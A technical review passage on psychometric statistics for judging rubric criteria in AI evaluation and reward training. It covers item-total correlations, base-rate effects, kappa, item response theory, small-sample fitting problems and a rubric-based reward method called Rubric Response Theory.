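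A negative item-total correlation is more informative than a low one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that item-total correlations must be positive under the Rasch model, a simple model from item response theory. The main step of the proof is that no two criteria can have a negative covariance if the chance of passing each criterion rises with one underlying quality and the verdicts are otherwise independent. A clearly negative value therefore means the criterion does not fit these assumptions, unless the table is so small that chance explains it.

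Reversed wording is the easiest cause to fix, since the analyst only has to recode the column. A wrong answer key has the same effect, because the strongest candidates lose the mark. Truong and colleagues found something similar in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. One prompt is a request, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that wrote about literal birds scored better on this test of harmful stereotypes than models that interpreted the word as meaning a woman.

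Partial credit can also produce a negative value. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, used 1,240 chemistry answers that human graders had marked against 27 pass/fail criteria. One question has separate criteria for a full and a partial explanation of the same point. The graders evidently awarded one or the other, since the weights of that question's eight criteria add up to 8.9 but the best student scored 7.9, the total without the partial criterion. The best answers therefore fail the partial criterion, which lowers its item-total correlation. The AI judge tended to award the partial credit where the graders had not, and agreed with them on only 16% of those verdicts.

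A conflict between goals, such as privacy and helpfulness in the address example, produces a negative correlation even when the rubric contains no mistake. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the cause is conflicting goals or a mistake in the rubric, so test designers use it to choose which items to inspect. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* sent items with correlations below 0.15 to experts for discussion and kept some items with negative correlations.

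The corrected item-total correlation works fairly well for choosing which benchmark questions to inspect. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) used benchmarks with known bad questions to measure how often each statistic ranked a bad question as more suspicious than a good one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The corrected item-total correlation did so 79% of the time on high-school maths and 87% of the time on two other AI benchmarks. On the maths questions, the average of a question's correlations with each of the other questions did better, at 89%. Truong and colleagues used a related average to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and expert reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. Both studies treated language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items,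 so the success rates may not carry over to rubric criteria.

### Rare violations and the base-rate limit

For a pass/fail criterion, the correlation has a simple form. If $p$ is the pass rate, $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average totals (over the other criteria) of responses that pass and fail, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those totals, then

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The fraction measures how much worse the failing responses do on the other criteria. The square root depends only on the failure rate. It peaks at 0.5 when half the responses fail and shrinks towards zero as failures become rare.

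| Pass rate | $r$ if failing responses score one standard deviation lower | Highest possible $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The last column gives the highest possible item-total correlation, assuming that totals follow a normal distribution and that the responses failing the criterion are exactly those with the lowest totals. At a 99% pass rate, this maximum is only 0.27, below the cut-off of 0.30. A criterion that catches rare safety violations will therefore look weak on this measure, however accurately it detects them.

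The 2025 guidelines go further and state that items with a variance close to zero "must be removed". A criterion with a 99% pass rate has a variance of 0.0099, so applying this rule would probably remove a ban on threats from most rubrics. The rule makes sense for a questionnaire, where an item that everyone answers the same way wastes respondents' time, but not for a safety rubric.

Rarity does not account for every low correlation. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Borderline Personality Disorder Checklist* reports on a questionnaire of 47 items, each scored from 1 to 5. Gambling had an average score of 1.16 and a corrected correlation of 0.16. Hitting others was nearly as rare, with an average of 1.32, but its correlation was 0.41. The urge to kill oneself averaged 1.60 and had a correlation of 0.63. Gambling is probably also less related to the disorder, and its correlation does not separate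 this from the effect of rarity.

An analyst can reduce the problem by reporting the gap in average totals separately from the pass rate, or by using the biserial correlation, which the guidelines recommend for pass/fail items. The biserial correlation divides $r$ by the ceiling in the last column of the table. For failing responses one standard deviation below the rest, it is 0.63 at a 50% pass rate and 0.37 at 99%, so the disadvantage at high pass rates shrinks but remains. Neither remedy increases the number of failures in the data. If 1% of responses break a rule, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no violation, and the correlation in those groups is undefined.

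The base rate also affects agreement between a judge and human graders. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them awards a pass:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade held-out chemistry answers after seeing five marked examples. On the criterion that elements combine to form compounds, which 88% of all students met, the judge agreed with the human graders on 27 of 29 answers (93.1%), but kappa was 0.000. On the criterion about whole-number ratios, which 93% of students met, accuracy was 89.7% and kappa was again 0.000. A judge that passes every answer gets a kappa of zero even when its accuracy is high, because that accuracy comes entirely from the high pass rate.

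A third criterion from the same question, about a fixed mass of one element, also had 27 of 29 verdicts right but a kappa of 0.473. In the counts that give this value, the judge and the human both failed exactly one answer. Without that answer, kappa would have been about zero. When failures are this rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether the judge can detect them, and kappa depends on a few answers.

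The choice of responses can push a criterion's pass rate to 100%. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined 30 Korean essays, six by students and 24 by four language models, which three readers marked on 16 criteria. All 72 ratings of the models' essays reached the maximum for spelling and related norms, so that criterion has no item-total correlation among the models' essays alone. The criterion for suitable register received the maximum in 70 of the 72 ratings. When the student essays are included, the two criteria account for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the 18.35-point gap between the models' average and the students'.

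Spelling is therefore useful for comparing these models with students but not for comparing the models' essays with each other. Training requires the second comparison because the responses in a group normally come from one model.

### How near-duplicate criteria raise each other's correlations

A criterion can also have a high corrected correlation just because the rubric repeats it. The correction removes the criterion itself from the total but leaves any copies in. Suppose a rubric has ten unrelated criteria with equal variances, so every corrected correlation is zero. If the developer adds a reworded copy of one criterion, and the judge always gives both versions the same verdict, each version has a corrected correlation of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. A third version with the same verdicts raises this to 0.55.

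Developers can easily write a safety rubric with several criteria about tone ("is polite", "is respectful", "avoids harsh language") and only one about privacy. The tone criteria would raise each other's item-total correlations, and the privacy criterion would have a lower one.

Real rubrics show high correlations between criteria. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants scored 210 AI-written reports from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precise execution and format. Although an expert had reviewed the draft rubric to make the criteria mutually exclusive, the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution) and averaged 0.60. With the five criteria on a common scale, the corrected item-total correlations are 0.66 to 0.77, compared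 with 0.79 to 0.86 without the correction.

All five criteria have excellent item-total correlations by the usual cut-offs, but this may be because better reports are better in every respect or because the criteria overlap in meaning. Each report's five marks also came from a single expert, so a good overall impression could have raised them together. Asthana and colleagues suspect that the five criteria reflect two or three underlying qualities.

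One way to check whether criteria overlap is to remove the quality they share first. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which grades search results on five criteria, fits a model of each document's overall relevance and then correlates the residuals. On one collection, the raw correlations also averaged 0.60, but the residual correlations averaged only 0.123, below the 0.2 level above which the paper treats a correlation as a warning sign. Most of the agreement between criteria in that rubric therefore came from shared relevance rather than near-duplication.

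Reading the criteria is an alternative, though readers disagree too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used two language models to check the rubrics for 200 mental-health conversations. One model flagged 8.5% of the rubrics as redundant, the other flagged 3.5%, and both flagged the same 2.5%.

### Agreement with an outside standard

The item-total correlation is an internal measure, since it compares a criterion only with other criteria in the same rubric. Preference accuracy and agreement with gold labels are external measures, which use a standard from outside the rubric. A criterion can score high on one kind of measure and low on the other.

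An invented data set contains 100 responses to requests for private information. Four criteria on service require a response to be polite, clear and complete, and to offer a next step. Fifty responses are thorough and pass all four, and the other fifty are curt and fail all four. A fifth criterion forbids revealing personal data, and 16 of the thorough responses and 4 of the curt ones fail it. Experts accept a response only if it passes this fifth criterion.

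Politeness has a corrected item-total correlation of 0.96, but its correlation with the experts' decisions is -0.30 because thorough responses leak private information more often. The privacy criterion has an item-total correlation of -0.30 but matches the experts' decisions every time. A developer who deleted criteria with item-total correlations below 0.30 would therefore remove the only one that measures what the experts care about. With equal weights, the total score's correlation with the experts' decisions would fall from -0.10 to -0.30, even though the remaining criteria would agree with each other perfectly.

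The Korean essays contain a milder version of this conflict. Students had the lowest average total but the highest average for creative content, at 4.44 points, while the four models averaged between 0.56 and 2.78. A teacher who values originality would want that criterion even though it conflicts with the total. However, the three readers agreed poorly on creativity, so some of the conflict may be noise.

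Experiments suggest that internal statistics help in selecting criteria, but that the criteria also need to be checked for whether they suit the task. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated candidate revisions of criteria, tested them on sample responses, and favoured those whose scores varied between responses and stayed stable between judges. This produced the most variation, but 17.84% of the chosen criteria did not suit the task. Removing unsuitable candidates first gave slightly less variation and slightly better agreement with human preferences, 49.9% against 49.0% on 750 pairs. That gain is about seven pairs, so the share of unsuitable criteria is stronger evidence for the check than the improvement in agreement.

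Agreement between judges is another internal standard. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. It also cites a contrary result, in which a method called CalibratedRubric dropped criteria on which judges disagreed and agreement with human gold labels rose. The results might differ because dropping a criterion that judges cannot apply removes noise, whereas clearer wording may lead every judge to the same wrong reading.

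No study appears to have published item-total correlations for HealthBench's criteria or for any safety rubric. The available studies use external standards instead. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compared safety verdicts with human labels on 236 responses. A judge given a rubric written for each prompt agreed with the human labels 95.3% of the time, while the same judge given a generic safety instruction agreed 87.3% of the time. These figures measure agreement on the final verdict, so they cannot show which criteria produced it.

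*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether HealthBench rubrics score an original medical answer above a version containing hallucinations. Questions with more criteria produced fewer ties, but when the scores differed, the original was less often the higher-scoring answer. Extra criteria improved the separation between the two answers at first, and then the gain levelled off. Some of the later criteria evidently separated the answers for reasons unrelated to the hallucinations.

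HealthBench's criteria belong to particular conversations, so an analyst would need many responses to each conversation for a meaningful correlation. Reused safety rules are easier to study. Li and colleagues already have scores and preference accuracy for each of their ten rules, so they could calculate each rule's item-total correlation and compare it with the rule's preference accuracy without any new judging.

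## Discrimination and difficulty in item response theory

A criterion's item-total correlation depends both on how closely its verdicts follow the rest of the rubric and on how many responses pass. Item response theory gives these two properties separate numbers. It also replaces the total score with a latent quality, an unobserved property of the response that all the criteria supposedly measure. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the theory's foundations to 1960s work by Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. Most large school assessments now use the theory, including the international PISA study.

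### The two-parameter model

Call the latent quality of a response $z$, and place each criterion on the same scale at a point $b$, its difficulty. A response well above $b$ should usually pass and one well below should usually fail, so the chance of passing should depend on the gap $z - b$. Multiplying the gap by a number $a$, the discrimination, sets how much each unit of the gap counts. The result can be any number, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

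$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(z-b)}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same function, and when $a = 1$, the two formulas differ only in that the criterion's difficulty replaces the second response's score.

The chance of passing a criterion follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against response quality $z$. It is near zero for very poor responses, reaches 50% at $z = b$, and levels off near 100%. Changing $b$ shifts the curve left or right, and changing $a$ changes its slope, which is $a/4$ at the midpoint. When $a = 1$, the chance of passing rises from 27% one unit below the difficulty to 73% one unit above it. When $a = 2$, it rises from 12% to 88%. The curve is flat when $a = 0$ and falls when $a$ is negative, which means better responses pass less often.

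Quality has no natural unit, so analysts usually fix the scale by giving $z$ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Discrimination therefore depends on which responses are in the table. Suppose a criterion has $a = 2$ across responses from many models. If one model's responses vary half as much in quality, an analyst who standardises that model's responses separately will get $a = 1$ for the same criterion and judge.

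*A 13-item Health of the Nation Outcome Scale*, a validation of a psychiatric questionnaire, gives conventional labels for the size of the discrimination parameter $a$. Values from 0.65 to 1.34 are moderate, values above 1.70 are very high, and an infinite value is "perfect". The last label is misleading because an infinite estimate usually means the sample was too small.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model gives every criterion the same discrimination, so the curves differ only in position. A criterion that is harder than another for good responses is therefore also harder for poor ones. The two-parameter model lets discrimination vary between criteria, so the curves can cross, and which of two criteria is harder can depend on the quality of the response.

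The choice between the models also affects how an analyst scores a response. Write $x_j$ for the verdict on criterion $j$, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The most likely value of $z$ is the one at which

$$\sum_j a_j (x_j - P_j) = 0$$

This equation depends on the verdicts only through the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j x_j$. Under the Rasch model the weights are equal, so only the number of passes matters, as de Ayala (2022) shows in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*.

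In the invented example about a colleague's address, response B protects the address but lectures the user and offers no alternative, while response D reveals the address and passes every other criterion. The Rasch model ranks D above B because D passes three criteria and B passes two. The two-parameter model ranks B higher only if the privacy criterion's discrimination exceeds the combined discrimination of the other two criteria on which the responses differ. That is unlikely, because the privacy verdicts conflict with those on the rest of the rubric. Discrimination measures how closely a criterion follows the shared quality, so a criterion can have low discrimination even if failing it is a serious violation.

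The assumption of equal discrimination fits safety benchmarks poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, chose the two-parameter model for the same reason. The standard deviation of the discriminations ranged from 46% to 97% of their mean, depending on the benchmark.

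The case against the Rasch model is weaker than the likelihood-ratio test results suggest. The Rasch model had the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily, on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the two-parameter model adds 200 to 1,300 discrimination parameters, estimated from about 170 language models. But the likelihood-ratio test relies on an approximation meant for samples much larger than the number of parameters, so it isn't decisive either.

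They also tried a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of passing. Exam boards use it for multiple-choice questions, where weak candidates sometimes guess correctly. The model improved the fit only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as measured by AIC, which penalizes extra parameters less than BIC does. They suggest that lenient judging may be the cause, since a judge that sometimes passes bad responses has the same effect as guessing. A rubric judge could produce the same effect.

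### How discrimination relates to the item-total correlation

The two statistics have a simple relationship under certain assumptions. Suppose the judge's verdict depends on a hidden continuous score, which has a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, and the response passes if this score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If both the hidden score and quality are standardised and normally distributed, the hidden score equals $\rho z$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The chance of passing then rises with $(\rho z - \tau)/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and matching this to $a(z-b)$ gives

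$$a \approx 1.7\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}, \qquad b = \frac{\tau}{\rho}$$

The factor of 1.7 converts from the normal curve to the logistic one, and $\rho$ is the biserial correlation with latent quality. Correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to discriminations of about 0.5, 1.0 and 3.5, respectively.

Latent quality is unobserved, so analysts use a criterion's biserial correlation with the total score in place of its correlation with quality. Dawber, Rogers and Carbonaro (2009), in *Robustness of Lord's Formulas for Item Difficulty and Discrimination Conversions*, note that Lord called this approximation crude, because the total contains measurement error and may have a differently shaped distribution. In their simulations, the approximation recovered low and moderate discriminations well even when ability was skewed. They also cite earlier advice to use it only with about 80 items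 and 2,000 test-takers. A ten-criterion rubric has far fewer items, and its total is a noisy measure of quality.

The formula works well with a better stand-in. *State of the psychometric methods* compares two sets of discriminations for 51 questions about depression, one from a fitted item response model and one converted from each question's correlation with an estimated common factor. The two sets correlated at 0.98. For "I felt hopeless", the values were 4.46 and 4.20.

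Discrimination is more useful than the item-total correlation for criteria that are rarely violated. Suppose quality is normally distributed and two criteria both have $a = 2$, but the first has $b = 0$ and the second has $b = -3$. Half of all responses pass the first, and almost 99% pass the second. The correlation between verdict and quality is 0.61 for the first and 0.21 for the second, although their curves are equally steep. A cut-off of 0.30 on that correlation would reject the second criterion, whereas a cut-off on $a$ would keep or reject both.

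### Item information

Discrimination is a single number for the whole curve, but a verdict is more useful for estimating the quality of some responses than others. If a response is so good that it will almost certainly pass, we learn very little from a pass. Item information measures how much a verdict narrows the estimate of quality at a given value of $z$.

Suppose two responses differ slightly in quality. The difference in their chances of passing is proportional to the slope of the curve, which is $P' = aP(1-P)$. The random variation in a single verdict has variance $P(1-P)$. Information is the squared slope divided by this variance:

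$$I(z) = \frac{(P')^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2 P(1-P)$$

This quantity is Fisher information, which differs from the mutual information between scores and preference labels. It peaks at $z = b$, where it equals $a^2/4$, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak. A steeper curve also levels off sooner, so its information falls faster away from $b$. The table compares two criteria.

| Latent quality | Chance of passing ($a=2$, $b=0$) | Information | Chance of passing ($a=1$, $b=2$) | Information |
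|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 73% | 0.20 |

For average responses, the first criterion provides about ten times as much information as the second. For responses two standard deviations above average, the second provides more than three times as much as the first, despite having half the discrimination. They provide equal information at a quality of about 1.4. Anyone claiming that a criterion "carries signal" therefore has to specify the quality of the responses. A criterion can also lose its value during training, even if its wording stays the same, because the chatbot's answers improve.

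When verdicts are independent given quality, the information from different criteria adds up, and the standard error of the quality estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Four criteria like the first one give a standard error of 0.5 for an average response but 1.9 for a response at $z = 2$. Verkuilen and Johnson (2024), in *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory*, convert information to reliability at a given quality with the formula $I/(1+I)$. A reliability of 0.9 therefore requires total information of 9. Even if every difficulty matches the response exactly, that takes nine criteria with $a = 2$ or 36 with $a = 1$, and most rubrics have fewer than 36.

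Benchmarks can also give too little information about the safest models. On Anthropic Red Team, a 1,000-prompt benchmark that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, 67 of 77 language models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts. The item response model still separated them, placing models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 nearly five units apart on the quality scale. But a score of 0.999 means a single unsafe response, so one wrong verdict could move such a model a long way on that scale.

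### What the model assumes

All these formulas depend on three assumptions, which Chen and colleagues set out for exams. The first is that one latent quality accounts for everything the verdicts have in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three latent qualities to describe their eight safety benchmarks. When this assumption fails, the fitted $z$ tends to reflect whatever most of the criteria share, which may not be what the developer cares about.

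In the earlier invented data set on private information, the thorough responses passed every service criterion but leaked personal data more often than the curt ones. A fitted model would place the thorough responses high and the curt ones low. If the two groups sit at $+1$ and $-1$, the privacy criterion has a discrimination of about -0.84, since 68% of the thorough responses and 92% of the curt ones pass it. Item response theory therefore gives the same misleading result as the item-total correlation, because "latent quality" in this rubric means good service.

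Second, the chance of passing must rise with quality. A partial-credit criterion like the one in the chemistry rubric breaks this assumption because the best and worst responses both fail it. No S-shaped curve fits that pattern, so the estimated discrimination could be near zero even though the criterion identifies middling answers accurately.

Third, once quality is known, the verdict on one criterion must not help predict the verdict on another. Reworded copies of a criterion violate this assumption, so the formula counts the same information twice. A judge that reads the whole rubric in one call may cause a milder version of the problem, because a favorable verdict on one criterion can make a favorable verdict on the next more likely.

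### Fitting the curves

An analyst must estimate the quality of every response and the two parameters of every criterion from the table of verdicts alone. For any set of these values, the model gives the probability of each verdict, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole table. Fitting the model means searching for the values that maximize this likelihood.

One approach estimates each response's quality along with the criteria's parameters. Marginal maximum likelihood, which is more widely accepted, instead assumes that quality follows a distribution, usually a standard normal, and averages over it. A common algorithm for this starts with rough guesses for $a$ and $b$ and computes how plausible each quality level is for each response. It then refits every criterion's curve using those plausibilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

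The procedure gives no finite estimate of $a$ when a criterion separates the responses perfectly. Suppose six responses have known qualities of -1.5, -1, -0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the lower three fail a criterion while the upper three pass. With $b = 0$, the likelihood of these verdicts is 0.14 if $a = 1$, 0.38 if $a = 2$, 0.84 if $a = 5$ and 0.99 if $a = 10$. A steeper curve always fits better, so no finite value of $a$ is best. If the response at -1 had passed while the one at -0.5 still failed, no value of $b$ would separate the passes from the fails. A very steep curve would then make at least one verdict nearly impossible, so the estimate would be finite.

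Perfect splits can easily occur by chance in small groups. If one of eight responses fails a criterion unrelated to quality, there is a one-in-eight chance that it is also the worst of the eight. The criterion then splits the group perfectly, and its estimated discrimination is infinite. If all eight pass, the difficulty has no finite estimate either.

The problem persists in larger samples. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) covers 29 language models' answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. Depending on the starting guesses, 14% to 26% of the questions had an estimated discrimination above 5. The paper caps these values at 5. The top-ranked models stayed the same across starting guesses, but the numerical estimates shifted.

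Verkuilen and Johnson regard any discrimination above 5 as suspect when quality has a standard deviation of 1. They list small samples and near-duplicate items as causes, the latter because the fitted quality can come to reflect what the duplicates measure. An item with such high discrimination dominates the scores. If a rubric has ten equally difficult criteria, one with $a = 5$ and nine with $a = 1$, the first provides 74% of the information at that difficulty. For a test of $J$ items, they suggest treating a share above $4/J$ as clearly a problem, which would be 40% here.

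The usual remedy is a *prior*, a distribution that specifies in advance which values are plausible. The fit balances the likelihood against the prior. In the example with six responses, a log-normal prior with a median of 1 and a spread of 0.5 on the log scale brings the estimate down from infinity to about 1.1. That value is sensible, but it comes almost entirely from the prior. In *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*, König, Spoden and Frey (2022) studied a more flexible version for small samples, in which the data help set the priors.

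### The split-half test and sample size

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether fitted discriminations replicate in new data. They randomly split their language models into two halves of at most 96 models each and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten random splits. AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

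| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, an AdvBench item with an estimated discrimination of 4 in the first half would typically have had an estimate of about 1.1 in the second. Choosing the highest estimates favours items that were overestimated by chance, and a second sample doesn't repeat those errors. A developer who fitted the model to a rubric and kept the criteria with the highest estimated discrimination would have the same problem.

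Priors can improve retention without making the estimates more useful, because they pull extreme estimates down and so leave less room for discrimination to fall in the second half. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would retain 100% but be useless for choosing items. A separate test provides better evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model with priors on 75% of the language models and used it to choose short sets of informative items. On the remaining models, these sets of 25 items estimated the three latent qualities with 3% to 24% less error than random sets of the same size. The fitted parameters therefore contain information about the items, though the gain was negligible for one of the three qualities.

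Guidance from human testing suggests that about 90 rows are too few. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, reports recommended minimums of 200 to 500 people for the two-parameter model. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) says that 500 is usually advised. In its simulations, which linked different versions of a test, samples of fewer than 100 people did not recover the true parameters adequately, while samples of 100 or 500 were justifiable under certain conditions.

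Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, simulated classroom tests of 20 questions with true discriminations between 1 and 2. With 40 students and no missing answers, the fit failed in more than half of the runs. When it succeeded, the largest estimated discrimination in a test averaged 5.77. The typical error in a discrimination was 1.29 with 40 students, 0.61 with 100 and 0.36 with 200. Guessing 1.5 for every question would have given a typical error of 0.29, so even with 200 students the fitted values were less accurate than assuming that all questions discriminate equally. The Rasch model, which makes that assumption, is therefore a reasonable choice for a small table even when the assumption is false. This argument is weaker when discriminations vary as much as they do on the safety benchmarks, because using a single value for every question would then give larger errors.

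Another option for small tables is to convert biserial correlations into item parameter estimates. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *Alternative Methods for Item Parameter Estimation* that modified estimates of this kind worked slightly better in some conditions, such as small samples or short tests, if ability was normally distributed.

None of these minimums accounts for very rare failures. Even if the quality of every response were known exactly, 500 responses would give a standard error of about 0.18 for the discrimination of the $a = 2$ criterion that half of them pass. For the $a = 2$ criterion that almost 99% pass, the standard error would be about 0.51, because only about seven responses fail. Reducing it to 0.18 would take nearly 4,000 responses. Discrimination is therefore a fairer measure of rare violations than the item-total correlation only when the table is large. The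 tutorial *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* recommends simulating the planned study to find the necessary sample size, and a developer could include the expected failure rates in the simulation.

Ten safety rules reused across tens of thousands of responses easily provide enough data for calibration, although responses to the same prompt are not fully independent. Criteria written for a single prompt are much harder to calibrate, because eight responses are too few to estimate even one discrimination parameter without a prior. Yazdani and colleagues and CalibratedRubric nevertheless apply item response models to rubrics.

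## Item response models applied to rubric rewards

Yazdani and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, train a neural network to predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording. The network uses patterns learned from thousands of other rubrics to compensate for the shortage of responses to each prompt. They call the method Rubric Response Theory (RRT) and compare it with the usual weighted sum of verdicts.

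### How RRT scores a response

Both rewards feed the same training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares rewards only within that group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

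RRT's reward is an estimate of the response's latent quality $z$. A text-embedding model turns the prompt and the criterion into numbers, and two small networks convert these into a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. Given the verdicts $x_j$, the reward is the value of $z$ that maximises

$$\sum_j \Big[x_j \ln \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big) + (1-x_j)\ln\Big(1-\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)\Big)\Big] - \frac{z^2}{2}$$

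Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same S shape as the logistic curve. The last term is a standard normal prior on quality, which keeps the reward finite when a response passes every criterion.

The small difference between the curves affects the ranking of responses. The logistic curve ranks responses only by $\sum_j a_j x_j$, so the difficulties of the criteria don't affect the order. With the normal curve, passing a criterion raises a response's score more if the criterion is hard, and failing one lowers the score more if the criterion is easy.

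Suppose a rubric has two criteria, both with $a = 1$. The first forbids threats and has $b = -2$, so a response of average quality passes it 98% of the time. The second asks for a lawful alternative and has $b = 0$. A response that makes a threat but suggests an alternative gets a reward of -0.62, while one that makes no threat and suggests no alternative gets -0.43. An equally weighted sum would score both at 0.5. RRT therefore penalises a rare violation more than a common shortcoming, which a safety developer would usually want. But the penalty is larger only because the violation is rare, so a formatting rule that was equally easy to pass would count as much as the ban on threats.

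As the chatbot improves, criteria become easier for it to pass. After each training step, RRT holds the quality estimates fixed and adjusts the network so that its predicted curves fit the latest verdicts better. This is a rough version of the alternating procedure analysts use to fit item response models to exams.

Two features of the design could cause trouble in a safety rubric. First, the reward doesn't use the weights that people assigned to the criteria. Second, the network restricts discrimination to values above 0.05, because the method assumes that better responses pass every criterion more often. A privacy criterion that conflicts with the rest of its rubric would have a negative discrimination in an unrestricted fit. If the network learned to give it the minimum instead, failing it would have roughly a twentieth of the effect of failing a criterion with $a = 1$. Yazdani and colleagues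 limit their claims to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared target, and suggest modeling several latent qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

### A gain on one model out of three

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, with GPT-5.5 giving one pass/fail verdict per response and criterion. It used four datasets: Medical and Science, which have automatically written rubrics; RaR Science, which Gunjal and colleagues built; and RubricBench. Each condition had one training run.

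Averaged over the four datasets, the model trained on the weighted sum met 73.4% of criteria and the RRT model met 75.1%. Without the updates during training, RRT reached 74.6%. The RRT model's weighted score was also 1.7 points higher, so ignoring the assigned weights did not visibly hurt the score on these rubrics. On the Medical and Science sets, the RRT model led by 2.8 to 5.6 points on every band of criteria except one of the two easy bands. Its typical answers were also shorter.

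The gain did not appear on the other two models, where RRT led the weighted sum by only 0.1 points (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and trailed it by 0.2 (Qwen3.5-2B). Averaged over the three models, the advantage is about half a point. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs, so chance variation between runs could account for some of the 1.7-point gain on Qwen3.5-4B. That model was the only one of the three that reasoned before answering, and the study did not test whether this affected the gain.

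### What discrimination added

None of the training runs isolates the effect of discrimination. Two of them fixed every discrimination at 1 and scored 1.0 to 1.2 points below RRT without updates, but they also replaced difficulties predicted from text with difficulties estimated from observed pass rates on a few responses. Other experiments in the paper come closer to isolating the effect.

One experiment tested how well the method predicts a hidden verdict after estimating the response's quality from its other verdicts. The score is the chance that a method rates a random pass as likelier to pass than a random fail, so guessing scores 50%. Averaging the other verdicts scored 69.3%, and predicting from the text alone scored 74.1%. Combining text and verdicts scored 79.4% with discrimination fixed at 1 and 79.5% with predicted discriminations. On RubricBench, the fixed version did better,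 at 77.2% against 76.6%. RubricBench has only 847 training prompts, compared with 5,000 for each of the other datasets, so the network may have had too few examples to learn useful discriminations.

Both versions scored 65.8% when the test compared only verdicts on the same criterion. Most of the success in the pooled test therefore comes from predicting which criteria are hard. Even these predictions from the text were only moderately accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 between predicted difficulty and the actual failure rate.

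A second experiment tested how many criteria the judge could skip, with a target correlation of 0.95 between the training signals from the chosen criteria and from the full rubric. The table shows the share of criteria left unjudged, using responses from trained models.

| Criteria chosen by | Medical | Science | RaR Science | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10.7% | 15.2% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
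| Discrimination | 20.0% | 18.0% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Item information | 20.0% | 20.5% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| Item information, updated after each verdict | 20.8% | 22.9% | 18.3% | 21.9% |

Item information combines discrimination with difficulty. On Medical, selecting criteria by discrimination alone saved as much judging as selecting them by information, but on RaR Science and RubricBench it was no better than chance. Highly discriminating criteria are of little use if every response in the group is far above or below their difficulty. The experiment did not include selection by difficulty alone, which might have done as well as selection by information.

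Selecting criteria also works during training. When RRT used only half the criteria, selected by updated information, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of the model trained on the weighted sum with all criteria judged, and judge requests fell by 49% on Medical and Science. Compared with judging all criteria, selecting half at random lowered RRT's score by 1.6 points, and selecting half by information lowered it by about 1.2. Most of the saving is therefore possible because the reward still works when criteria are missing.

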